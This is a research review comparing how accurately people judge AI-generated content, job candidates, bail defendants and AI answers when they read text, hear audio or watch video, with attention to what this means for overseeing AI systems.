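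Silent video gives similarly mixed results. In Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-made clips of films, historical scenes and nature. They recognised 79% of the clips that a program had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-made, so their d′ for the Veo 3 clips was about 0.2. Veo 3 can generate matching speech and background noise, but the experimenters removed the sound. Hearing it might have helped viewers or misled them further.

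In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people to judge fake and real videos of public figures with the sound on. Participants recognised 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real videos, and were equally confident about both. They then ticked the cues they had used. Those who cited the speaker's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, caught 84% of the fakes, while those who cited production quality caught only 48%. Using several kinds of cue did not significantly improve the detection of fakes. Since people chose their own cues, these figures can't show that teaching someone to watch the face would help.

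Skill in one medium may not carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same 172 young adults judge whether faces and voices were AI-generated. Participants beat chance on both, but there was no evidence that those who were good at one were also good at the other. Their confidence predicted their accuracy only for faces. An organisation that selects raters by testing them on pictures therefore shouldn't assume they will also judge sound well.

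### Posts with pictures and calls with AI agents

A picture can help people recognise a machine's work even when the rest of the message is text. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, collected judgements from 785 people on 8,925 human-made and AI-made posts. For social media posts with text and a picture, d′ was 2.83, and for text-only posts it was 0.87. If people had used a neutral threshold, they would have been right about 92% and 67% of the time. (The article describes its average d′ of 1.64 as slightly better than guessing, but this corresponds to about 79%.)

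When people suspected AI, it was often because the text and the picture did not match, a cue that is only available when both are present. But the picture could also be machine-made, so people had a second item to inspect for signs of AI. The comparison therefore does not show that a picture makes machine-written text easier to recognise.

For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) invited 200 people to video calls of at least ten minutes without telling them that the other party would be an AI agent. Each agent combined a language model with a synthetic voice and face, and had instructions to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of the participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they had never realised.

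Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, followed by the tone and pattern of the voice and odd facial expressions. Some noticed delays in the agents' replies, which took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation. The picture received the most "unrealistic" ratings and the words the most "very realistic" ratings. Software showed the opposite pattern, with the best text detector doing better than any audio or video detector.

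The 80.5% figure is probably too high. Participants learned at the start of the questionnaire that the other party had been an AI system, then answered a question about how long they had taken to realise it. Few people like to admit they were fooled, and knowing the outcome easily changes what people remember. The study included no calls with human partners, so it can't show how many people would have mistaken a real person on a poor connection for a machine.

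### Origin and correctness

A tenant who asks a talking AI assistant about a rent increase may recognise the synthetic voice within seconds, but will still not know whether the notice period it gives is right. Stiff movements and slow replies come from the programs that produce the assistant's face, voice and words. They can be excellent evidence that the speaker is a machine, but if they occur equally often with right and wrong answers, they don't help the tenant detect an error.

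The same applies to the political speeches. People who correctly judged that Biden or Trump had given a speech had not checked whether anything in it was true. Both genuine and fabricated speeches may contain accurate or false statistics.

Judging people's relationship is different from both, because how well they know each other affects how they talk. The correctness of a written answer has no similar effect on how a program sounds when reading it aloud.

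People confuse whether AI made something with whether it is true. In Shen and colleagues' study, a leading reason participants gave for thinking a news item was AI-made was that it did not seem true. They were also less willing to believe or share posts they thought were AI-made. This shortcut can't help an overseer who knows that every answer comes from an AI system, since it would lower their trust in every answer equally.

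Recognising that a post is AI-made does not always stop people from wanting to share it. Shen and colleagues compared two sets of 50 posts. People were about equally sure that the posts in each set were AI-made, but their average willingness to share them, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for one set and 0.05 for the other. The posts people were more willing to share had a stronger emotional effect, seemed more trustworthy, and had text and pictures that fitted together better.

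### Oversight tasks that depend on sound and picture

In some oversight tasks, the sound or picture is the output to be checked. *Omni-Judge* (2026) collected people's ratings of videos that Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 had generated from written prompts. Raters scored both systems lower for synchronising sound with movement than for matching the sound to the general content of the picture. One Sora 2 video contained speech without matching lip movements, and one Veo 3 video had the sound of typing while the hands stayed still. These are errors in the output itself, and a rater needs both sound and picture to notice them.

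Video can also show that a robot knocked over a cup or came too close to someone, even if its written log records only that it finished the task. But the video must capture the relevant detail, which was depth in the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Sometimes the judge needs to know where a message came from. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which criminals used a deepfake video call to steal $25 million. An employee who receives payment instructions in such a call has to decide whether the person on the screen is really a colleague. Flaws in the face or voice are relevant but unreliable evidence, so calling the colleague back on a known number is a better check.

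Many tasks combine the two kinds of question. In an AI-generated video about wiring a plug, a viewer may notice that a finger passes through the cable or that the narration lags behind the hands. But to tell whether the brown wire is going to the right terminal, the viewer needs to know how to wire a plug or have a reliable diagram.

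## Evidence from job interviews and court hearings

An employer who has read a candidate's record can also meet the candidate, and a court that has a defendant's file can also see the defendant in person. Both hope the richer channel will help them predict what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. Later events often show whether they were right, so researchers can score these decisions against outcomes. The court decisions also have far higher stakes than most lies told in laboratory studies.

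### Predicting grades with and without an interview

In 1979, the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asks whatever they like. By the end of their training and one further year, these students did not differ meaningfully from their classmates in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, cite this as a sign that the interviews had been useless. The case cannot show whether the interviews made the school's choices worse, because nobody made the same choices without them.

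Dana and colleagues had the same people make predictions with and without an interview. At Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, they received the student's earlier average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Sixty-eight of the interviewers also predicted a second student's grades from the record alone.

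| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone, used as the prediction | 0.65 |
| Participants with the record only | 0.61 |
| Participants with the record and an interview | 0.31 |

Interviews roughly halved the correlation between participants' predictions and actual grades, which Dana and colleagues attribute to the dilution effect. After an interview, predictions correlated between 0.53 and 0.67 with earlier grades, depending on the type of interview. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, their correlation with actual grades would have been roughly 0.58 × 0.65, or 0.38. The actual correlation was no higher, so participants seem to have relied less on earlier grades without gaining any useful information from the interview.

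In one group, interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions. After a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began choosing answers by a rule, regardless of the truth. If the first letters of the last two words of a question came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was "yes" or the first option, and otherwise it was "no" or the second. None of the interviews broke down. Predictions after these interviews correlated 0.42 with actual grades, compared with 0.20 when interviewees answered the same kinds of question truthfully and 0.29 after ordinary conversations. These differences could easily be due to chance.

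Participants who received random answers felt just as well informed. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average agreement that the interview had given them valuable information was 3.31, compared with 3.00 and 3.12 in the other two groups. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, meaning that people can build a coherent impression from almost anything an interviewee says. They describe a job candidate whose interviewers admired how composed she was after arriving 25 minutes late. She thought she was early because she had the wrong time, but nobody asked a question that would have revealed this.

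In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The interviews did not make their predictions less accurate. Predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one. The interviewees were different people, and their earlier grades predicted actual grades less well than in the first study (a correlation of 0.37), so participants had less useful information for an interview to dilute. The evidence of harm therefore comes from one experiment, which used seven semester averages from five interviewees and in which participants had to conduct the interview as well as judge it.

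The viewers then learned that half of the interviews were random and guessed which kind they had seen. They recognised 13 of the 32 random interviews and wrongly called 3 of the 32 truthful ones random. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1, which means they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but their criterion (c) was about 0.8, which means they were very reluctant to call an interview random.

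People also want interviews even when they would predict better without them. Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to another 169 students and asked which kind of interview would help them predict most accurately. Of these students, 57% preferred a random interview to none. Preparing an interview may add to people's confidence in it. *The illusion of validity* reports that putting effort into writing interview questions made people think the questions were more valid but did not improve them.

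Professional recruiters may make similar mistakes. Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid (2016), in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*, report that information from unstructured interviews can make hiring decisions worse. According to Scientific American, hiring managers in the study chose between pairs of profiles based on real airline employees. All saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores.

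### The case for keeping interviews

Defenders of interviews can reply that the problem is the lack of structure. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same prepared questions, which makes their answers easier to compare. Dana and colleagues cite four reviews from 1988 to 1994 in which structured interviews predicted job performance somewhat better than unstructured ones.

But an interview can predict performance and still not improve on predictions made from the record alone. The correlation of 0.31 in the first experiment compares favourably with the usual figures for unstructured job interviews, yet the same participants predicted much more accurately without interviews. A fair test of a structured interview would likewise compare decisions made with it to decisions that the same people make from the records alone.

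Another defence of interviews is that they reveal rare but decisive facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that predicts a weekly trip to the cinema will fail if the person has just broken a leg. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting broken legs, they would predict more accurately than formulas, and they generally don't. Dana and colleagues point out that Meehl treats all errors as equally serious. An interviewer who prevents one disastrous hire may make up for several ordinary mistakes.

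They still doubt that interviewers can find the real "broken legs", the rare facts that should override a statistical prediction, without also imagining many false ones. Their experiments did not test this, because they measured only how well predictions matched grades overall. The objection also matters for AI oversight, where an overseer may care much more about one dangerous failure than about many small errors.

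### Bail judges and an algorithm that saw only the files

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, as well as the defendant's demeanour and clothing.

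In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict missed court dates from the defendant's charge, record and age. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear.

A full comparison between judges and the algorithm is harder, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free. Kleinberg and colleagues first got around this by using differences between judges. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The researchers took this released group and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest.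 They knew the outcome for each defendant because all of them had in fact gone free.

They then compared the simulation with the next most lenient fifth of judges, whose release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower than that of the most lenient fifth and whose defendants missed 9.9% fewer court dates. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient judges did. By jailing 6.6 points more, it could have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. The stricter judges had jailed many low-risk defendants while releasing others who were more likely to miss court.

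To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They used the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with the same number of missed dates. These figures would be too optimistic if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the files did not show, but Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

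The algorithm may have outperformed the judges because it made better use of the files, so its advantage does not by itself show that seeing defendants is useless. In a more direct test, the researchers trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" uses only the file, and releases defendants whose files resemble those of people judges usually release. It did much better than the real judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the factors missing from their data "create noise, not signal".

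Those factors include the defendant's appearance, the judge's mood and anything else about the hearing that the data left out. Demeanour could carry some useful information but be outweighed by the other factors. The predicted judge also benefits from averaging over many judges' decisions, which removes individual inconsistencies much as majority voting did in the experiment on friends and strangers. Isolating the effect of seeing the defendant would require a comparison with bail judges who decided similar cases from the file alone.

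People can make reasonable predictions from a file alone. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment tool. None of them saw a defendant, so the experiment does not show whether meeting the defendants would have made their predictions more or less accurate.

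### Hearings by video link

On 1 June 1999, Cook County, which includes Chicago, began holding most of its felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television instead of in person. The defendant sat in a basement room and appeared on a monitor in the courtroom. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 to see whether the change affected how much money defendants had to post to go free.

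Average bail, adjusted for inflation, rose by about $21,000, or 51%, when the video hearings began. It rose by between 54% and 90% for each of six major offences that the researchers examined separately. Homicide and serious sexual assault cases, which still had live hearings, served as a comparison. Bail in those cases rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. There were few such cases, so the margin of error allows for a rise of about 30%, which is still well below 51%.

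The sudden jump makes a gradual trend, such as growing concern about crime, an unlikely explanation. But the video hearings differed from live ones in several ways besides the medium:

- The black-and-white picture had poor contrast and sometimes flickered, and dark-skinned defendants were especially hard to see.
- Defendants had to look at a monitor instead of the camera to see the judge, so they could seem to be avoiding eye contact.
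- The defence lawyer was in the courtroom, had usually never met the defendant, and could not exchange a quiet word during the hearing.
- Hearings lasted about 30 seconds on average.

The county had also moved its bail hearings from local police courts to one central court only months earlier. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell which of the differences between live and video hearings caused the rise. They cite an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned lawyers to some defendants who appeared by video. Those defendants were more likely to get lower bail or release without payment, so access to a lawyer can change the result even when the medium stays the same. Locke Bowman, a co-author, had brought a lawsuit against the video hearings, and the county abandoned the hearings in December 2008.

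Even if video caused the whole increase, the study would not show that it made judges less accurate, because Diamond and colleagues measured bail amounts and did not compare how many defendants later failed to appear. Judges may have become more cautious about everyone, which would be a change in response bias, or worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The UNC School of Government's *impact of remote bail proceedings on bail decisions* notes that the study covered only felonies and bail amounts, and reports finding no research on misdemeanours or other conditions of release.

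In a study of immigration courts by Walsh and Walsh (2008), summarised by Diamond and colleagues, people who attended their asylum hearings in person in 2004 and 2005 were nearly twice as likely to be granted asylum as people who appeared by video. It is not clear how the courts chose which cases to hear by video, so the two groups may have had claims of different strength. The difference in grant rates also does not show which hearings were more accurate, since judges may have believed too many false claims in person or rejected too many true ones by video.

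### The dispute over demeanour

American courts disagree about how much is lost when a judge sees someone by video instead of in person. One federal appeals court ruled against sentencing by video because "television is no substitute for direct personal contact". Another federal court, deciding whether to medicate a defendant by force, found that watching him by video was as effective as having him in the room. In 1997, a New Hampshire court allowed video bail hearings, noting that nobody had offered evidence that they led judges to set higher bail. Diamond and colleagues present their results as that missing evidence.

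*Regulating Remote Courts*, by Chicago Appleseed, an advocacy group critical of remote hearings, argues that judges use their impressions of an accused person's credibility, competence and wellbeing when deciding on release. This does not show that the impressions are accurate, and both the weakness of visual cues to lying and the veil experiments give good reason to doubt that they are.

Physical presence can also make people seem more believable without helping observers judge them more accurately. Diamond and colleagues cite studies in which mock jurors rated children who testified in person as more honest, accurate, intelligent and attractive than children who testified by closed-circuit television. The difference could come from response bias alone, meaning a greater tendency to believe children seen in person, whether or not they are telling the truth.

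This psychological evidence weakens only the argument that live hearings help juries detect lies. The US Constitution separately gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court has allowed an exception for a child to testify by closed-circuit television, to spare the child from facing an alleged abuser, but it rejected a rule that would have allowed video testimony more widely in federal criminal trials.

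A meeting can also produce new information. A defendant standing beside a lawyer can whisper that the criminal record contains a mistake, and the lawyer can correct it before the judge decides. An appeals court said trial judges were better placed to decide on bail because they could question people face to face and probe what was unclear. Speakers may also behave differently when others can see them, as Brundell's participants did.

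Diamond and colleagues recommend that courts run and evaluate pilot programmes before changing a whole system. To measure accuracy, a pilot could randomly assign bail cases to live or video hearings, with the lawyer beside the defendant in both. A second judge could record a decision from each file alone, without affecting the defendant. Researchers would then need to follow the released defendants and compare the channels at the same release rate, because judges who jail more people will have fewer missed court dates even if they choose whom to jail at random.

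## Experiments on AI answers read and heard

A text-to-speech program can read out an AI system's written answer word for word. An experimenter can therefore show the text to one group and play the recording to another, without worrying that a speaker phrased things differently for a microphone or camera. Few researchers have done this, and most of them measured what people liked or believed, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

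### One hundred prompts in two channels

The most thorough comparison of preferences is the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues. They selected 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, using only conversations without a set topic. Each prompt had two answers from language models, and the text-to-speech program Kokoro read all 200 aloud in the same neutral female voice.

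Of the 106 people recruited in the United States, 12 failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Everyone read the earlier part of the conversation on the screen, then read or heard the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Each person judged answers to up to 20 prompts, which produced about nine ratings per answer in each channel.

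| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per trial | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average gap between the two ratings when a rater declared a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from raters' individual tastes and lapses. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. The average of nine unreliable ratings is therefore fairly reliable. The differences in reliability between text and audio could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12 for the averages), so it is not clear that listeners agreed with one another less than readers did.

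Listeners rated the answers about six points higher than readers did. The readers' ratings closely matched those of the people who had originally held the conversations, while the listeners' ratings were about seven points higher than those original ratings. An equal rise in every answer's score does not change which answer wins, but it would matter to a developer who keeps only the answers above a fixed score.

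Longer answers got higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners can't use length as a shortcut because they can't see at a glance how long an answer is. Giving less credit for length would be an improvement if the extra words are padding, but could be a mistake if they make the answer more complete.

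### How large a difference raters needed

Listeners declared winners on much smaller rating gaps than readers did. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as a lower threshold for having a preference, but listeners may also have used less of the slider. Dividing each gap by the spread of that person's ratings shrinks the difference between listeners and readers but doesn't remove it. On one set of 30 prompts, readers' gaps were 1.40 times their spread and listeners' gaps were 1.11 times theirs.

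The difference matters when developers convert ratings into winners and ties. When listeners declared a winner, half of their rating gaps were 20 points or less. A developer who relied on text ratings to set a rule that any gap below 30 points is a tie would therefore discard more than half of the listeners' stated preferences.

The voice might also have made the answers sound alike. As a test, 48 new raters heard answers to 30 of the prompts in one of three other voices. On these prompts, the average gap was 41.4 points for readers and 29.3 for listeners who had heard the original voice. It was 28.1 for listeners who heard a male voice from the same program and 26.1 for those who heard a female voice from another program, so the narrower gap was not specific to one voice.

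The average gap was 36.7 with the most expressive voice, which came from a program called Chatterbox. Its pitch varied almost twice as much as the original voice's, but it also spoke about a quarter faster. Only 16 people heard it, too few to establish that the gap differed from the one with the original voice.

In a second test, people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. When the user and the assistant had different voices, the average gap was 29.1 points, close to the 31.9 for readers of the same prompts. When they shared one voice, the gap was 16.5 points, but this figure is less reliable because ten of the 22 people in that group gave nearly the same rating to everything. Still, the results suggest that the gap depends partly on how developers render the speech, not only on whether people read or listen.

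### Prompts whose winner changed

One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts with some detail, and the other gave one. Readers rated the three-fact answer 82.2 and the one-fact answer 47.8, while listeners rated them 58.2 and 90.7. A reader complained that the second answer contained only one fact. A listener thought the first had strayed from the request, because the user had asked for a single fact.

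This prompt produced the largest disagreement of the hundred. The next two largest both involved a fault in an answer, but the disagreements went in opposite directions. In one, the user asked for a six-month professional wrestling story. The livelier answer crowned its champion after three months and then broke off. Readers gave it 44.9 and listeners gave it 90.1. Listeners heard over a minute of narration and had no text to look back at, which made it harder to check whether the plot covered six months.

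In the other, a recommendation for something light to watch ended with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers treated this as clutter and rated the two answers almost equally. Listeners had to hear all of it, and rated the faulty answer 33.7 and the alternative 75.2.

Broukhim and colleagues chose these examples because the disagreements were large, so chance probably inflated them, and new raters would probably disagree less. Still, the examples suggest that a channel may expose one kind of fault and hide another. A reader can easily check an answer against the request, but may also skip a passage that doesn't belong in the answer.

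Raters' written reasons loosely fit this pattern. Across 658 comments, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" and "response" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners consider whether the answer serves the person, while readers focus on its content.

### Would two panels of readers agree?

Readers and listeners preferred the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the roughly 50 expected by chance. Broukhim and colleagues warn developers not to assume that preferences collected from readers will hold for speech.

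The warning may be right, but the 53% is not enough evidence for it on its own. Two panels of readers would also disagree on some prompts, because the panels would be made up of different people and some pairs of answers are about equally good. The channel makes a difference only if readers and listeners disagree more than two panels of readers would.

At first sight, the reliabilities imply that two panels in the same channel would usually agree. If preferences follow a bell curve and those of two panels have a correlation of r, the panels should pick the same winner on this share of prompts:

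½ + arcsin(r)/π

With r at 0.74 or 0.81, the share is 76% or 80%, so 53% would be very low. But those reliabilities describe ratings of all 200 answers across different prompts. Raters may agree that both answers about fish are good and both answers about wrestling are poor, which raises the reliability but doesn't show which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

Broukhim and colleagues give a more direct baseline in an appendix. For 30 of the prompts, they repeatedly split each panel into two random halves and counted how often the halves picked the same winner. On average, the halves agreed on 54% of prompts in the text panel and 56% in the audio panel, with intervals running from 43% to about 70%. The 53% agreement between channels is therefore well within the range for two halves of the same panel.

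This baseline is probably too low, for two reasons. First, a half-panel has only four or five raters. Two full panels would agree more often, on roughly 60% of prompts by the formula above. Second, the 30 prompts were unusually hard to agree on. All continued an earlier conversation, and the reliability of the averaged ratings was only 0.45 for text and 0.66 for audio. However, with 100 prompts, the 53% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is consistent with a baseline of 60%.

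The appendices also report that a single rating matched its whole panel's choice of winner on 60% of prompts in audio and 61% in text. Broukhim and colleagues give chance as about 50%, but that is too low because each rating is also part of the panel's average. With nine raters and no ties, random ratings would match that average about 61% of the time.

Raters usually agreed when one answer was clearly better. Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate the answers. On the fifth of prompts where a model's ratings of the two answers differed most, a single person's rating matched the panel's 76% to 78% of the time. Readers and listeners also agreed more when both panels had strong preferences. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns pairs of answers that are close in quality.

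The prompt-by-channel analysis is better evidence that the channel matters. It uses each person's rating of one answer minus their rating of the other, so it accounts for differences between individuals. It compares a model in which each prompt has a single preference shared by both channels with one in which the preference can differ between channels. The second model fitted much better than noise would explain (p < 0.001). The shifts in preference between channels had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so on about two thirds of prompts the shift was less than 13 points in either direction.

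A shift of 13 points can reverse only a close decision. The analysis is therefore evidence that the channel changes some preferences, but it does not show how often the channel changes the winner. The average shift was not significant, so no single correction would turn the text ratings into audio ratings.

The reversals may also depend on context. On the 40 prompts that make sense only after the previous turn of the conversation, the winner differed between channels 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the other 60. Noise alone should not push disagreement above 50%, so the 68% may reflect a real reversal. But 40 prompts is a small sample, and the researchers divided the prompts in several ways, so the result could be due to chance.

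Two additional panels, one reading and one listening to all 100 prompts, would show whether panelists agree more within a channel than between channels.

None of these results concerns correctness. A quarter of the prompts were factual questions, and some of the answers may well have been wrong, but the raters only said how good they found each answer. The results therefore don't show whether readers or listeners chose better when they disagreed. The researchers also removed offensive material and left out conversations about safety and refusals, so the results don't show how people would judge a dangerous answer they heard.

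### Answers written for listening

Broukhim and colleagues' raters heard answers that language models had written to be read. Cho, Jedema and colleagues had already found in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) that such answers suit listeners badly. They gave GPT-4 80 everyday questions and had three people rate each answer in each channel, text and audio, from 0 to 2.

| | Text | Audio |
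|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three differences were statistically significant. When listeners gave low marks for length or information, they nearly always thought there was too much. The channel made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. But nearly every answer got full marks for accuracy in both channels, so this is weak evidence about whether listeners miss mistakes that readers catch.

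Cho and colleagues then tried to make models write answers that suit listening. They based instructions for the models on advice from radio journalism, such as using simple sentences and avoiding too many names and numbers. They also collected 20,000 comparisons from people who could only hear the answers, and used them to train two 7-billion-parameter models. When they combined the instructions, examples and training, listeners preferred the new answers to the old ones or rated them equal in about three quarters of comparisons.

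The instructions alone cut GPT-4's answers from an average of 182 words to 37. Listeners liked the shorter answers at least as well as the longer ones 88% of the time. They rewarded more than brevity, since the best version of Falcon, a small model, wrote slightly longer answers than before.

An answer one fifth as long has less room for qualifications. A tenant who hears the notice period for a rent increase, but not the exception for their lease, may be happier with the answer and worse informed. The instructions told the models to keep key information, but Cho and colleagues measured only preference, length and readability, and did not check what the models left out. Training models on listeners' preferences could therefore lead them to omit details that a person would need to notice a mistake.

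*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later translated the collection into Japanese to train models that speak. Its scoring guide has a separate grade for answers that are accurate but unsuitable for speech because they contain bullet points or web links. This at least stops scorers from confusing an awkward answer with a false one.

### Whether a voice makes answers more believable

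A person may believe an answer more readily if they hear it, even if they have no preference between that answer and another. In experiments by the psychologists Schroeder and Epley (2016), adding a humanlike voice to a script made people more likely to think a human had written it. In one comparison, people who heard an actor deliver a speech credited it to a human more often than people who read the same words, whether a human or a computer had written it. The voice therefore shifted their response bias towards answering "human" and did not evidently help them tell human writing from computer writing.

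Users of an AI assistant already know that a machine wrote the answer, so they can't make this exact mistake, but they may still give it some of the trust they would give a person. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Believing Anthropomorphism* with 2,165 adults in the United States. Participants asked what looked like a language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. All of them saw the same prewritten answers, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

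People who also heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated its answers as more accurate, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall. They were also no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere, though such statements are only a guide to whether they would have done so. The increase in perceived accuracy varied by topic and was smaller for medication and careers.

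Because the voice only repeated text that stayed on the screen, an ideal judge would have given the same ratings with or without it. But Cohn and colleagues did not compare true answers with false ones, so the voice may have raised belief in both equally or made them harder to tell apart.

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two experiments with about 400 participants each in Germany. Each participant received six answers to questions such as how many bones the human body has or what to do if you meet a wolf. Half of the answers were accurate, and the others contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. One group read the answers as search results, and the other heard an Amazon Alexa voice read the same words. Everyone rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on scales from 1 to 7.

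Listeners rated the answers as more credible than readers did in both experiments (5.66 to 5.44 and 5.75 to 5.54). False information lowered readers' ratings by about 0.6 points and listeners' ratings by a little under 0.4. In the second experiment, the ratings of accurate and false answers were 0.47 standard deviations apart for readers and 0.33 for listeners. This suggests that listeners were less sensitive to falsehood as well as more inclined to believe, although these differences are not values of d′, because people gave ratings instead of verdicts.

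Utz offers two explanations. People in a conversation usually assume that what they hear is true, much as truth-default theory holds, and speech is harder to process because listeners can't go back to look for inconsistencies.

The result held up in a second experiment that Gaiser and Utz had registered in advance, which makes it stronger than most in this field. Three features still limit it:

- Each participant saw only three false answers, so the effect may depend on those particular falsehoods.
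- Readers thought they were using a search engine and listeners a smart speaker, and people may trust the two products differently whatever the channel.
- Accurate answers already averaged almost 6 out of 7. A voice that makes everything more believable has more room to raise the ratings of false answers, which would narrow the difference even if listeners noticed just as much.

Text gave readers little protection in any case. They rated the false answers at about 5.2 out of 7.

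The second experiment did not replicate a related finding from the first. In the first experiment, readers trusted an answer that named no source less than one from a reputable source, while listeners trusted both equally. In the second, readers and listeners both trusted the two kinds of answer equally, so it gives no good evidence that readers trust an answer less when it names no source.

Other comparisons of speech and text have had conflicting results. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites studies in which speech seemed more trustworthy than text, and one in which people found a news site more credible in text than in audio. It also cites a study in which people remembered a short passage better after hearing it and a longer one better after reading it, so length may matter as well.

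Evidence about video is scarcer still. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 experiment in which Sundar and colleagues tested messages in a chat app. People found videos more credible than sound or text, thought about them less carefully and were more likely to believe false ones. Sound and text did not differ. The messages did not come from an AI system, but the results are a reason not to assume that adding a face would help users notice mistakes.

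### Persuasion and everyday use

A talking AI system might also be more persuasive than one that writes, but the largest recent experiments on AI persuasion did not test this. In all four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had, and the researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages.

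These experiments show that an AI system does not need a voice or a face to outdo skilled people at persuasion. They don't show whether its advantage would grow or shrink in a spoken conversation. Having to type may handicap human experts more than a machine, since some of their skill may lie in tone and timing. A synthetic voice could make the system more credible, as it did for Gaiser and Utz's listeners, or it could remind people that they are talking to a machine.

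*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) randomly assigned people to daily use with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. It studied users' emotional wellbeing and did not measure whether they believed wrong answers.

A companion report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that people with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than the other two groups, while people with text more often wanted step-by-step guidance or help with documents. Ordinary usage records are therefore a poor way to compare channels. If people who type ask harder questions, they will get more wrong answers even if they judge each one as well as people who use voice.

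### Catching wrong answers by ear

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to a real test of error detection. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, they had people accept or reject a system's answers to short factual questions that users had typed into Google. They chose the questions so that the system was right exactly half the time. Participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gained nothing for rejecting.

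Four groups of 75 people each allow a comparison of channels. In all four, the system gave its answer, its confidence as a percentage, and evidence from Wikipedia. The evidence was either one sentence or a whole paragraph, and participants either read everything on a screen or heard it.

| Evidence | On screen | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, about 15 seconds in all when spoken | 74.7% correct | 75.6% correct |
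| A paragraph, 30 to 40 seconds in all when spoken | 77.6% correct | 70.4% correct |

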